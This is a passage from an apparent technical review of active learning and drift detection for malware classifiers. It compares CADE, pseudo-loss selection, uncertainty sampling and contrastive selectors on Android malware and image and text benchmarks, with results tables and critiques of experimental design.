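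A simulated analyst then inspected the examples in ranked order. Precision is the share of inspected examples that belong to the withheld class, and recall is the share of the withheld class found so far. The result for each run is the highest F1 reached at any point on the list. This is an upper bound, because a real analyst wouldn't know where to stop. Effort is the number of examples inspected to reach that F1, divided by the size of the withheld class.

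Yang and colleagues mainly compared CADE with a plain autoencoder and with Transcend, an earlier drift detector. The autoencoder had the same layers as CADE but no contrastive loss. Transcend computes how poorly a new example fits a class, then the share of that class's examples that fit at least as poorly. If the share is near zero for every class, the example counts as drifting. They used the classifier's softmax probability as Transcend's measure of fit. In the supplement to *CADE*, they also ranked examples by lowest softmax probability, which is close to uncertainty sampling.

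| Method | F1, Drebin | Effort, Drebin | F1, IDS2018 | Effort, IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADE | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.72 | 1.48 | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| Transcend | 0.80 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 1.45 |
| Lowest softmax probability | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 1.70 |

CADE and the plain autoencoder differ little apart from the contrastive loss, so the gap in their performance shows the benefit of that loss. The plain autoencoder needed a threshold of 0, because at 3.5 its precision and recall were both zero.

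Softmax probability did much better on Drebin than the comparison with Transcend would suggest, and came within 0.05 of CADE. It failed on IDS2018, where its recall averaged 0.67 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.47. A recall of 1 in two runs and 0 in the third would produce those figures. Transcend's recall had the same mean and standard deviation. An F1 of 0.56 on IDS2018 is also no better than flagging the whole test set, which, based on the class sizes, would average about 0.59 there and 0.53 on Drebin.

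Those baselines are high because the withheld classes made up about 38% of the test sets on average for Drebin and 44% for IDS2018. In a real month, a new family might make up 1% of the pool. CADE's average precision and recall on Drebin imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 2.5% of the familiar apps. With the same recall and false-flag rate, in a pool of 4,000 apps with 40 from a new family, it would find 38 of them and wrongly flag about 100 others, for a precision of 28%. That could still be acceptable for selection, because all the flagged apps would fit into a budget of 200 labels.

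A team would also have to choose the margin m and λ without examples of the new family it hopes to find, and a poor choice can greatly reduce detection performance. On IDS2018, raising m from 10 to 15 lowered CADE's F1 from 0.96 to 0.77, while raising m to 20 increased F1 to 0.98. Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced F1 to 0.67. On Drebin, the same changes lowered F1 by at most 0.05. Changing the 3.5 threshold had little effect on either dataset.

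CADE's performance also depends on the number of known classes. Yang and colleagues tested it on Windows malware with the security company Blue Hexagon, training on the largest families and testing on the following month, which contained at least 155 unseen families. F1 was 0.97 with 5 known families, 0.95 with 10 and 0.87 with 15, compared with 0.76 for Transcend with 15. Every known family had at least 298 training samples. Chen and colleagues' first training year is much harder, with 104 families and 3,061 malicious apps, about 29 per family, and a MAD computed from so few apps can be noisy.

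Yang and colleagues traced most of the errors with 15 families to new variants of known families, some of which lay further from their family's centroid than the unseen families did. They found the same pattern on Drebin when they withheld the FakeInstaller family. Two other families, GingerMaster and Plankton, then had few early samples to train on, and many of their later apps looked new. *LAMDA* (2025), which applies CADE's distances to Android malware from 2014 to 2024, also finds that some families stay stable while others shift notably. A new family can also be missed when it resembles old ones. In *FARM*, detection of the withheld family vobfus was inconsistent because it behaves like two known families, fareit and zbot.

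All of these results measure novelty detection, not how much a classifier gains from retraining on the selected examples. The test counts a new variant of GingerMaster as an error, although its label might be very useful. It also counts a hundred near-copies from one unseen family as a hundred successes, although most of their labels would be redundant. CADE ranks all flagged apps in a single list, and Yang and colleagues suggest clustering them so that analysts can label a few from each cluster. In their one retraining experiment, which had a single round, CADE's selections helped more than Transcend's, but the experiment didn't include random selection or uncertainty sampling.

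### When most apps are benign

The Drebin test had no benign apps, but about nine in ten apps in a realistic pool are benign. Chen and colleagues found that when benign apps are included, CADE struggles to detect new malware families and often places them among the benign apps. They trained an autoencoder with CADE's type of loss on benign apps and two malware families, airpush and fakeinst. When they gave it apps from a third family, admogo, it mapped about half of them inside or near the benign region.

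This is partly because CADE's contrastive loss treats all differences between classes alike. It trains the encoder to place an airpush app as far from a fakeinst app as from a benign one, so the encoder isn't trained to learn what malware families have in common. Nothing in this training places a new family near other malware. The benign class is also large and varied, so it is the most likely to have a member near the new family.

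The score makes this problem worse because the benign class has both a larger median distance and a larger MAD than the malware family. In the earlier example, an app is too distant from the benign class only if it is more than 3.75 from the centroid (2.0 + 3.5 × 0.5), whereas the limit for the malware family is 1.7 (1.0 + 3.5 × 0.2). A new malicious app 3.5 from the benign centroid therefore counts as familiar, however far it is from all known malware.

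Chen and colleagues respond with a hierarchical contrastive loss that distinguishes three degrees of similarity. For each app in a training batch, the loss sums three averages over that app's pairs with the other apps in the batch.

| Pair | Penalty at distance d | No penalty when |
|---|---|---|
| Two benign apps, or two malicious apps from different families | max(0, d − m) | d is at most m |
| Two malicious apps from the same family | d | d is 0 |
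| One benign and one malicious app | max(0, 2m − d) | d is at least 2m |

With m = 0.5, an airpush app and a fakeinst app incur no penalty if they are within 0.5 of each other, but each must be at least 1.0 from any benign app to avoid one. Malware should therefore form one large cluster made of smaller ones, with benign apps in a separate cluster. Averaging each kind of pair separately matters because some kinds are much more common than others. If one app in ten is malicious, 1% of random pairs contain two malicious apps and 81% contain two benign ones.

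This network's encoder feeds directly into a classifier that labels apps as benign or malicious, with no decoder or reconstruction loss. Training minimises the hierarchical loss plus λ times the classifier's cross-entropy loss. Chen and colleagues choose λ so that the two terms have a similar average size. Analysts must do more work under this scheme, because they have to name the family of each malicious app they label as well as decide whether each app is malicious.

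With the hierarchical loss, the admogo apps appeared in the malware cluster even though the network had not trained on any of them. The evidence for this is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of one family, and t-SNE can distort the distances between clusters. The classifier's results after retraining are better evidence that the loss helps.

If a new malware family is close to known malware, the classifier can classify it correctly without new labels. A selector that relies on distance alone may rank that family low because it looks less unusual. This is reasonable when the aim is a better classifier, because labels are most useful where the prediction is likely to be wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore needed a score that reflects how well the prediction agrees with the surrounding training data.

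### Pseudo loss

The score, pseudo loss, is an app's training loss computed with the predicted label in place of the true one. For an ordinary classifier, ranking by pseudo loss is equivalent to uncertainty sampling. Cross-entropy is −log of the probability the classifier gives the true class. Substituting the predicted class, whose probability is p₁, gives −log p₁, which ranks apps in the same order as the uncertainty score 1 − p₁.

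A contrastive loss needs pairs as well, so the selector finds the new app's nearest neighbours in the training set, enough to fill a batch. It gives the new app its predicted label and uses the true labels of the neighbours. The pseudo loss is the sum of three parts:

- the average of max(0, d − m) over neighbours whose label agrees with the prediction;
- the average of max(0, 2m − d) over neighbours whose label conflicts with it;
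- λ · (−log p₁).

The penalty for pairs from the same family drops out, because the classifier predicts only benign or malicious and doesn't name a family.

This example compares three apps, with m = 0.5 and λ = 1. The familiar app has only benign neighbours, all at distance 0.2, and the classifier predicts that it is benign with probability 0.99. The borderline app has equal numbers of benign and malicious neighbours, all at distance 0.5, and the classifier predicts that it is malicious with probability 0.60. The remote app has only benign neighbours, all at distance 1.4, and the classifier predicts that it is benign with probability 0.99.

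| App | Uncertainty, 1 − p₁ | Distance to neighbours | Pseudo loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Borderline | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.50 + 0.51 = 1.01 |
| Remote | 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.90 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.91 |

Uncertainty sampling picks the borderline app and can't distinguish the remote app from the familiar one. A selector that uses distance alone picks the remote app first. Pseudo loss ranks both the borderline and remote apps well above the familiar one. It is therefore a hybrid of the two approaches, and its results shouldn't count as a pure test of out-of-distribution selection.

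The pseudo loss weights conflict more heavily than distance. An app right beside neighbours of both labels scores close to 2m from the contrastive parts. An app whose neighbours all agree with its prediction scores nothing until they are more than m away, and they must be 3m away for it to score as much. Chen and colleagues give examples from two families. An app from a new family, umpay, lay between the benign and malicious clusters and had a very high pseudo loss. Two apps from fakeinst, a known family that had drifted, lay close to other malware and scored very low, so the selector would not choose them for labelling.

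Pseudo loss still depends on where the encoder places an app. If a new malware family uses only features common in benign apps, the encoder may place its members 0.2 from benign neighbours, and the classifier may give them a 99% probability of being benign. Their pseudo loss is then 0.01, the same as for the familiar app in the table. CADE would also miss them if its encoder placed them there. Distance can reveal a confident error only when the embedding preserves a difference that the classifier's prediction doesn't reflect, and in Chen and colleagues' design the classifier's only input is the embedding.

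## Experiments on fixed pools of images and text

Selectors use distance or uncertainty to predict which labels will help, and researchers test these predictions by retraining a classifier on the chosen labels. Outside computer security, they usually do this on a fixed pool. They take a public dataset, hide its labels, and reveal an example's label only when the selector picks it. Starting from a small labelled set, often a random one, they run the usual retraining loop and measure accuracy on a separate test set after each round. They plot accuracy against the number of labels to get a learning curve, and compare it with the curve from random picks. The vertical gap between the two curves is the extra accuracy from the same number of labels, and the horizontal gap is the number of labels saved in reaching the same accuracy.

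In this design, every selector chooses from the same pool and is tested on the same test set, and researchers can repeat a run from other random starts to see how much of a gap between selectors is due to chance. The design leaves out drift. Because the pool and the test set come from one shuffled source, a random sample of the pool already resembles the test set, so random selection is a stronger baseline than it would be against next month's malware. An example not selected in one round also stays available in the next, whereas a monthly replay moves on to new apps.

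### Two meanings of "contrastive"

Two methods from 2021, now mostly of historical interest, brought contrastive ideas into active learning. Despite their similar names, they have little in common.

Krishnan, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Contrastive Active Learning with Feature-guided Query Strategies*, trained an image network with a contrastive loss that uses the labels, as CADE does, and called the method supervised contrastive active learning (SCAL). To score an unlabelled image x, SCAL takes the class that the classifier predicts for it and compares its embedding z(x) with the embeddings z₁, z₂ and so on of the labelled images in that class:

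score(x) = the largest value of (zᵢ / ‖zᵢ‖) · z(x) over those images.

A low score means that x resembles none of them, and SCAL picks the examples with the lowest scores. A variant instead uses principal component analysis to fit a compressed description of the class, then measures how badly that description reconstructs the embedding. Both methods select the same number of examples from each predicted class.

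CADE measures novelty against the nearest known class, but SCAL measures it only against the predicted class. An image halfway between the cat and dog clusters is therefore a good candidate for SCAL, and Krishnan and colleagues' plots show SCAL picking images between clusters as well as at their edges. Uncertainty sampling would presumably pick some of these images too.

The SCAL experiments used CIFAR-10, an imbalanced version of it with 5,000 images in the largest class and 100 in the smallest, and SVHN, which contains house numbers from street photographs. Each run had ten rounds, with 1,000 labels per round, or 500 per round for the imbalanced set. The strongest competing method was BALD, which scores examples by the disagreement between dropout passes. The table gives SCAL's accuracy advantage, averaged over the ten rounds.

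| Dataset | Over random selection | Over BALD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| Lopsided CIFAR-10 | 14.9% | 5.1% |
| SVHN | 6.2% | 1.1% |

On the imbalanced dataset, SCAL needed labels for 44% of the pool to match a classifier trained on all the labels, while BALD needed 66% and entropy 70%.

These figures mix the effect of the selector with that of the loss, because Krishnan and colleagues trained SCAL's network with the contrastive loss and the other selectors' networks with ordinary cross-entropy. They therefore also ran several selectors under each loss. Selecting by SCAL's scores gave a more even mix of classes under both losses, and SCAL's scores with the contrastive loss did best. CoreSet, a selector that tries to leave no pool example far from a labelled one, did well with cross-entropy and badly with the contrastive loss, so the ranking of the selectors depends on the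 loss. The large gain on the imbalanced set is also partly due to the test set, which had the same number of images in each class and so favoured a selector that picks equally from each class.

The closest test to drift used photographs corrupted by blur, fog, noise and similar effects. After ten rounds, SCAL's mean corruption error was 21.6, against 30.5 for entropy, 31.5 for BALD and 34.4 for random selection. All the training images were clean, so the result shows how well a classifier withstands a change, but not whether the selector would have found corrupted images in the pool.

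The other method is contrastive active learning (CAL), which Margatina, Vernikos and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning by Acquiring Contrastive Examples*, designed for text. It involves no contrastive training at all. A "contrastive example" here is one that lies close to labelled examples in the embedding but gets a different prediction. For each unlabelled text x, CAL finds the nearest labelled texts and averages, over these neighbours, the Kullback–Leibler divergence

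Σ p(c) log [p(c) / q(c)],

where p(c) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c for the neighbour, and q(c) is the probability it gives for x. The sum is 0 when the two predictions agree and grows as they part.

Suppose the classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Uncertainty sampling would choose a review with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) first, but CAL scores it 0 if its labelled neighbours also get (0.5, 0.5). A review at (0.95, 0.05) with those same neighbours scores 0.83, although the classifier is confident about it. A review very unlike the training data scores 0 if the classifier makes the same confident prediction for it and its nearest labelled texts, however far away those texts are, because CAL doesn't use distance after finding the neighbours. CAL is therefore related to the part of pseudo loss that penalises conflict with neighbours, and it isn't out-of-distribution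 selection.

Margatina and colleagues tested CAL with the language model BERT on seven datasets of reviews, news, medical abstracts, and sentence and question pairs. They labelled 1% of the pool at random, then added 2% a round until they reached 15%, or 3,000 labels for the smallest pool and about 49,000 for the largest. CAL was clearly ahead on the three topic-classification datasets and slightly ahead of entropy sampling on three others. On the seventh, most methods tied. Entropy sampling was second best overall and beat every method based on clustering, including the hybrids.

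The order was less clear when they tested the final classifiers on text from elsewhere.

| Trained on, tested on | Random | Entropy | CAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 reviews, IMDB reviews | 76.3 ± 0.7 | 75.4 ± 2.0 | 79.0 ± 1.4 |
| IMDB reviews, SST-2 reviews | 82.5 ± 3.6 | 85.5 ± 2.5 | 85.0 ± 2.4 |
| Quora questions, Twitter paraphrases | 85.9 ± 0.5 | 85.1 ± 2.0 | 86.2 ± 0.2 |

The numbers are accuracies in percent, with standard deviations over five runs. Entropy sampling was less accurate than random selection in two of the three cases, though by less than one of its own standard deviations. This is weak evidence against uncertainty sampling under drift, where labels that sharpen a boundary for current data may help little on later data.

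Margatina and colleagues reversed CAL on one news dataset, so that it picked the texts whose predictions agreed most with those of their neighbours. Labelling 15% of the pool, which was tens of thousands of texts, left accuracy no higher than at the start. CAL itself did much worse when it found neighbours using word counts or embeddings from a version of BERT that had not been trained on the task.

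The CAL paper attributes CAL's edge over entropy to picks that represent the pool better, but its measure of representativeness is doubtful. It defines an example's density as 1 divided by the average distance to its ten nearest neighbours, and a batch's representativeness as 1 divided by its average density, so a batch of outliers scores high. CAL scores 2.69 and entropy 2.44, while random selection, which ought to represent the pool rather well, scores lowest, at 1.85. If the definition is right as printed, CAL and entropy both lean towards outliers.

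### When novelty is a fault

The datasets so far contain only examples relevant to the classifier's task, unlike real collections. A web search for pictures of dogs and cats will also return deer, cars and flowers, and an annotator who has to look at them spends effort on images that can't help the classifier tell dogs from cats. A selector that looks for unfamiliar examples will pick out these irrelevant images.

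Uncertainty sampling has the same weakness. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Optimization for Active Learning under Out-of-Distribution Data Scenarios*, point out that high entropy is both a standard reason to label an example and a standard sign that it belongs to no known class. In one of their examples, almost all the irrelevant data had high entropy. Krishnan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how often a house number got a higher score than a CIFAR-10 photograph. This happened 86% of the time with entropy and 94% with SCAL's score, where guessing would give 50%. So although networks can be confidently wrong on strange inputs, uncertainty still detects much of the novelty, and the contrastive score did only somewhat better in this test.

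Du, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Coding for Active Learning under Class Distribution Mismatch*, turned contrastive features to the opposite purpose from CADE. Their selector, CCAL, trains an encoder without labels, on altered copies of pictures. The semantic score S of an unlabelled image is its greatest similarity to any labelled image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and CCAL wants this to be high. A second encoder supplies a distinctive score D, also from 0 to 1, which is high when the image adds something to the labelled images it most resembles. The final score is

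(1 − e^(−x)) / (1 + e^(−x)) + D, with x = 100 · (S − 0.9).

The fraction works almost as a gate. It is about 0.99 at S = 0.95 and −0.99 at S = 0.85, and D can add at most 1, so an image well below the threshold of 0.9 can't rank above one well above it. Among the images that pass the threshold, D determines the ranking.

In the CCAL tests, the useful classes were two of the ten in CIFAR-10 or twenty of the hundred in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset. The irrelevant share of the pool ranged from 20% to 80%, and each selector received 1,500 labels a round. With 20% irrelevant images, almost every method matched a fully supervised classifier within five rounds. As the share grew, the ordinary selectors' performance fell towards that of random selection. At 80%, CCAL beat random selection by 2.4% on the two-class task and 7.7% on the twenty-class task after five rounds.

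Du and colleagues then replaced the contrastive encoders, one at a time, with an ordinary autoencoder. Accuracy fell by 3.7% when they replaced the encoder used for the semantic score, and hardly changed when they replaced the one used for the distinctive score. This suggests that contrastive learning helps identify which examples are relevant to the task, but has no particular advantage for finding the informative ones among them.

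A pool can also contain examples that no annotator could label. In *Deep Active Learning with Contrastive Learning Under Realistic Data Pool Assumptions*, Kim, Kim and Hwang (2023) built two pools that include both ambiguous and irrelevant examples. MixMNIST holds 60,000 handwritten digits, 18,724 irrelevant images of letters and 15,000 ambiguous digits. They made the ambiguous digits by blending pairs of digits with a generative model and keeping the blends on which ten classifiers gave two or three different answers. MixCIFAR60 holds 30,000 usable photographs, 15,000 photographs from closely related classes, which serve as the ambiguous examples, and 15,000 irrelevant images of scenes and house numbers.

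The selector trains an encoder contrastively on the whole pool and groups the embeddings into clusters. It skips the cluster with the highest share of rejected images. In each of the others, it finds the rejected image nearest to the centre and picks images slightly closer to the centre than that one. This is meant to select informative images, which lie far from the centre, while avoiding ones the annotator would reject. Each run continued until the annotator had found 300 usable digits or 20,000 usable photographs, and was measured by how many images the annotator had examined.

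| Selector | MixMNIST accuracy | Images examined | MixCIFAR60 accuracy | Images examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.8% | 440 | 68.0% | 39,270 |
| Least confidence | 96.8% | 6,582 | 69.9% | 42,676 |
| Entropy | 93.9% | 32,738 | 70.4% | 42,678 |
| DDU, designed to avoid ambiguous images | not tested | not tested | 67.4% | 32,162 |
| Random picks within contrastive clusters | 96.1% | 420 | 68.4% | 34,560 |
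| Distance within contrastive clusters | 96.7% | 406 | 66.4% | 27,891 |

On MixMNIST, an annotator using entropy sampling had to go through more than 32,000 of the pool's 33,724 useless images to find 300 digits, even though Kim and colleagues had given the uncertainty methods an extra "reject" class to help them avoid such images.

On the harder pool, the distance selector examined the fewest images but was also the least accurate. Entropy ended 4 points higher after examining 14,787 more images. Kim and colleagues report 420 images examined per point of accuracy for the distance selector and 606 for entropy, but they divide the total number of images by the final accuracy, which treats every point as equally hard to gain. If rejecting an image takes only a glance, a team might well prefer entropy. Kim and colleagues suspect that their distance threshold failed on MixCIFAR60 because, when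 a single rejected image lands near the centre of a cluster, the selector has to pick images close to that centre, which are the least informative.

None of this carries over directly to malware, because the value of labelling a novel example depends on whether it has a correct answer among the classifier's classes. A horse has no correct answer for a classifier that separates aeroplanes from cars, so its label is wasted. An app from an unseen malware family is still malware, and its label may be the most useful in the pool. The same distance in the same sort of embedding is therefore a reason to reject the horse but to label the app.

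Malware pools do contain ambiguous apps. Kim and colleagues let the annotator reject an ambiguous image, but a malware analyst may have to choose between benign and malicious, and will sometimes choose wrongly. Uncertainty sampling then collects more wrong labels because it favours ambiguous apps. Suppose an analyst mislabels 2% of clear apps and 20% of ambiguous ones, and 5% of the pool is ambiguous. A random batch of 200 apps would then contain about 6 wrong labels. If uncertainty sampling fills 60% of its batch of 200 with ambiguous apps, that batch would contain about 26. These wrong labels all enter the training set together, many of them close to the boundary that the labels were supposed to fix. The simulated reviewer in Miller and colleagues' experiment erred at one fixed rate on malware and another on benign files, so that experiment couldn't show this effect.

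### How many labels are few

The theory that favours typical examples at small budgets and uncertain ones at large budgets does not specify the budget at which to switch. Experiments from 2026 suggest that this budget varies a great deal between datasets.

Bhusal, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Fermat ProbCover*, study selection when there may be only a few labels per class. They build on ProbCover, which draws a ball of fixed radius around every example and repeatedly picks the one whose ball contains the most examples not yet covered. ProbCover uses no classifier and can choose all its examples before anyone labels anything. They replace its distance measure with the Fermat distance, which is the smallest total over all routes between two examples through others in the dataset, where a hop of length h adds h raised to the power p. With p = 3, one hop of length 1 adds 1, while ten hops of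 length 0.1 add 0.01 altogether. Two examples therefore count as close if a dense chain of others joins them and as far apart if an empty gap separates them, even if the straight line between them is short.

The new version of ProbCover beat TypiClust, random selection, margin sampling and the original ProbCover on most of eight datasets, chiefly of digits and satellite or aerial images. The exception was COIL-20, which has 1,440 photographs of 20 objects on a turntable. Margin sampling beat everything else there. The photographs form well-separated clusters, and Bhusal and colleagues take the result as a sign that exploration finished early. This makes sense, because once each tight cluster has a label, only the boundaries are left to learn. The number of labels that counts as few would then depend on how many separate groups the data form, as well as on the size of the pool.

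The comparison isn't quite even. Margin sampling started with one random label for every class, while the other methods started with none. But the classifier gave each example the label of its single nearest labelled neighbour. Such a classifier doesn't itself produce probabilities, so its margins are probably a poor guide to its mistakes.

Tron, Celisse and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat larger budgets in *k-Volume*. Their selector picks examples at random, with each example's chance proportional to the volume of the smallest ball around it that contains its k nearest neighbours (k = 4), so examples in sparse regions are more likely to be chosen. They prove that, with enough data and a suitable k, the first draw is spread evenly over the whole region that the data occupy. The selector can measure distances between the inputs or between the classifier's output probabilities. In the second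 version, a problem with ten classes has nine free probabilities, so volume grows with the ninth power of the radius, and an example whose neighbours are twice as far away gets 512 times the weight. Predictions near the boundaries between classes are usually sparse, so this version tends to favour uncertain examples.

The output version of k-Volume was best or close to best across the experiments, while entropy sampling was inconsistent. Entropy was among the best methods on simulated data with 20 features and one dominant class. On a real table of satellite measurements with up to 500 labels, and on three image datasets, entropy and CoreSet were the two worst methods, behind random selection. The image tests used embeddings from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. TypiClust led on images only within a narrow range of label counts, 60 to 110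 for handwritten digits, after which the output version of k-Volume led. On CIFAR-100, entropy was still behind at 5,000 labels, or 50 per class.

In *Budgeted Subset Selection with a Transferable Learned Value Model*, Lejeune Herman, Suykens and Goos (2026) learn a selection rule from earlier tasks instead of fixing one in advance. On fully labelled tasks, they measure how much each additional label improves the result, then train a model to predict that gain from information available before labelling. On a new task, the model scores the pool and a search picks a batch with high predicted gains and little redundancy. Across four kinds of selection problem, including active learning, the method matched or beat specialised methods on average. In active learning, they attribute the gain to the learned value and the redundancy penalty, not to the search.

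They also prove that a classifier trained with cross-entropy isn't enough on its own to estimate the expected gain from a label. The form of the loss suggests why. A label y pushes the output probabilities p towards y, in proportion to the difference between the two. If each label occurred as often as the classifier predicts, these pushes would cancel out on average. The classifier's own probabilities therefore give no reason to expect a label to push the output in any particular direction, so estimating the gain requires information from another source.

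A malware team could use past months with known labels as the training tasks. But the method assumes that the relation between what can be observed before labeling and the usefulness of a label stays the same on the new task, and drift could break that assumption.

### Why the rankings change between papers

Lejeune Herman and colleagues cite studies from 2020 to 2024 that found that no selection rule is best across tasks and that the rules' ranking changes with the budget and the dataset. The experiments above support this for uncertainty sampling, which came second in one paper and last in another.

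| Experiment | Labels at the start | Labels at the end | Place of uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Entropy above random, below SCAL |
| Margatina and colleagues, seven text sets | 200 to 3,270 | 3,000 to 49,000 | Entropy second, behind CAL |
| Tron and colleagues, satellite table | 10 | 500 | Entropy at the bottom with CoreSet |
| Tron and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 500 | 5,000 | Entropy at the bottom with CoreSet |

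The starting budget explains part of this. A classifier trained on 10 labels from six classes gives much less reliable uncertainty estimates than one that starts with 1,000 labels. The budget doesn't explain everything, since entropy also came last on CIFAR-100 with 500 starting labels. But CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, so that is only five labels per class. Budgets are easier to compare between papers as labels per class, or perhaps per cluster, than as totals.

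Class balance alone can reverse the ranking of methods. In Tron and colleagues' simulation with two features, TypiClust was the best method when the five classes were equally common and the worst when one class dominated. SCAL's advantage over BALD was four times as large on the imbalanced pool as on the balanced one. Malware pools are naturally imbalanced, so results from balanced image sets are a poor guide to them. Accuracy, the measure used in all these experiments, also hides errors on the rare class.

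A team with a real labelling budget can't tune a selector by trial, because, as Zhan and colleagues note, every new setting picks different examples, and someone then has to label those too. Bhusal and colleagues tuned the radius of their balls separately for each dataset. Du and colleagues fixed their threshold at 0.9 after seeing that it gave better accuracy than 0.7 or 0.8 on CIFAR-10, one of the datasets on which they report their main results. Kim and colleagues didn't tune their contrastive training, and think it would have done better if they had. Zhan and colleagues designed their selector to avoid the problem. It scores each example for entropy and for similarity to the known classes, and searches for batches that no other batch beats on both counts, so there is no weight to set between the two.

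The choice of baseline matters at least as much. An unlabelled pool can be used to train a network as well as to supply candidates for labelling. If only the proposed method gets this extra training, the comparison will count gains from training as gains from selection. Kim and colleagues' table allows a rough separation of the two effects. On MixMNIST, moving from ordinary training with random picks to contrastive training with random picks inside the clusters raised accuracy by 2.2 points at slightly lower cost. Choosing by distance added another 0.6 points. On MixCIFAR60, random picks inside the clusters gave accuracy 2 points higher than the distance rule but required 6,669 more examinations.

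Du and colleagues compared CCAL with two semi-supervised methods, which train on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. CCAL was ahead after a single round, but by then it had a round of new labels that the semi-supervised methods lacked. A fairer comparison would be with a method that labels the same number of randomly chosen examples and also trains on the rest of the pool.

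## The direct comparison on Android malware

Until 2023, the evidence that contrastive selection improves a retrained malware detector came from a single round of retraining by Yang and colleagues. They trained a linear classifier on Drebin, whose apps date from 2010 to 2012, and tested it on Marvin, a collection that runs to 2014, where it reached an F1 of 0.70. Adding 150 Marvin apps picked by CADE to the training set raised the F1 to 0.92, while adding 150 picked by Transcend raised it to 0.76.

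Joining two collections in this way probably makes drift too easy to detect. In *Transcending Transcend*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) examined the same pair of datasets, Drebin and Marvin, which the original test of Transcend had also joined. They measured how far the features of the test malware had moved from those of the training malware, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It was 697 for this pair, but averaged only 190 over a five-year record from a single archive.

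Chen and colleagues ran the first detailed comparison of the two selectors on timestamped apps spanning multiple years. Other researchers have since repeated it on the same data and applied its methods to datasets that cover longer periods.

### Two datasets and a simulated analyst

The replay used two sets of Android apps. APIGraph, named after the earlier study that listed its apps, has about 320,000 apps from 2012 to 2018. AndroZoo, named after the archive that supplied its apps, has about 100,000 from 2019 to 2021. In both sets, about one app in ten is malicious. The classifiers use the same kind of features as Drebin, with 1,159 for APIGraph and 16,978 for AndroZoo.

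The first year of each dataset was the initial training set, and the next six months were used for tuning. This left 66 test months on APIGraph and 18 on AndroZoo. The monthly budgets were 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels. An average test month has about 4,000 apps on APIGraph and 1,900 on AndroZoo, so 200 labels cover 5% of a month's apps on APIGraph and 10% on AndroZoo. On AndroZoo, 400 labels are twice the number of malicious apps that arrive in a month.

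Whenever a selector picked an app, Chen and colleagues labelled it with its current VirusTotal verdict instead of asking an analyst, on the assumption that verdicts settle on the correct answer over time. They took malware family names from AVClass2, a program that extracts them from antivirus reports. For AndroZoo, they sampled malicious apps from those flagged by more than 15 antivirus engines and benign apps from those flagged by none, which excluded apps with 1 to 15 detections. These are presumably the hardest apps to judge, and a real analyst would often label them wrongly. Leaving them out favours uncertainty sampling, which tends to pick ambiguous apps.

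The setting that fits the first year best isn't necessarily the one that works best under drift, so Chen and colleagues chose settings by running the retraining loop over the six validation months with 50 labels a month. For the linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates benign from malicious apps with a flat boundary in the space of features, one value of the main setting gave an F1 of 96.3% on held-out apps from 2012 and 87.9% during the validation months. Another value gave 95.8% and 90.0%. Several of the differences between selectors below are smaller than this two-point gain under drift.

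### The methods as first published

The main comparison kept each earlier method close to its original form. Uncertainty sampling ran with several classifiers and CADE with a linear SVM, all with cold starts. Chen and colleagues' method combines the hierarchical contrastive classifier with selection by pseudo loss and a warm start. These are the averages over the test months at 200 labels a month, in percent.

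| Classifier and selector | FNR, APIGraph | FPR, APIGraph | F1, APIGraph | FNR, AndroZoo | F1, AndroZoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, uncertainty | 14.07 | 0.86 | 88.47 | 40.31 | 70.24 |
| Neural network, uncertainty | 19.71 | 0.39 | 86.97 | 42.57 | 68.47 |
| Boosted decision trees, uncertainty | 24.71 | 0.56 | 82.71 | 42.97 | 67.28 |
| Linear SVM, CADE | 21.68 | 0.67 | 84.50 | 51.32 | 59.11 |
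| Hierarchical contrastive classifier, pseudo loss | 9.42 | 0.48 | 92.72 | 27.67 | 80.51 |

An average test month on APIGraph has about 385 malicious apps. At these rates, the SVM with uncertainty sampling misses about 54 of them, the SVM with CADE about 83, and the hierarchical classifier with pseudo loss about 36. The proposed method also led at the other three budgets on both datasets. On APIGraph, it reached the same F1 with 50 labels a month as the ordinary neural network did with 400, which is the basis for the study's claim of an eightfold reduction in labels.

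The two SVM rows are close to a direct comparison of CADE's score with uncertainty, since both use the same type of classifier, input features and cold start. CADE's F1 was lower at every budget on both datasets, by 3.5 to 16 points. A likely reason is that CADE measures distance in an embedding that the SVM never uses. An app can be far from every known class in that embedding and still be well on the correct side of the SVM's boundary, in which case adding its label changes the SVM little.

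The test wasn't even-handed, though, because Chen and colleagues tuned the SVM for uncertainty sampling but ran CADE with its original network and settings. Yang and colleagues' own tests on network traffic showed that CADE's results can depend heavily on those settings. CADE's printed false positive rate of 12.9% at 50 labels on APIGraph is probably a misprint for 1.29%, which agrees with the F1 of 71.70% printed beside it, as 12.9% hardly can.

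### CADE rebuilt

Chen and colleagues then improved CADE as far as they could. They trained the classifier on the embedding instead of the raw features, replaced the SVM with a neural network, enlarged the encoder to match their own, and tuned the settings. They ran CADE with both kinds of retraining. For uncertainty sampling, they gave the ordinary neural network a warm start. The table shows the F1 scores in percent.

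| Labels a month | Uncertainty, warm | CADE, warm | CADE, cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph, 50 | 84.89 | 86.32 | 86.36 |
| APIGraph, 100 | 87.95 | 87.22 | 88.40 |
| APIGraph, 200 | 88.53 | 89.99 | 89.26 |
| APIGraph, 400 | 89.21 | 90.55 | 89.06 |
| AndroZoo, 50 | 62.81 | 67.45 | 67.18 |
| AndroZoo, 100 | 64.04 | 70.92 | 61.20 |
| AndroZoo, 200 | 70.04 | 71.15 | 67.70 |
| AndroZoo, 400 | 75.52 | 67.99 | 77.89 |

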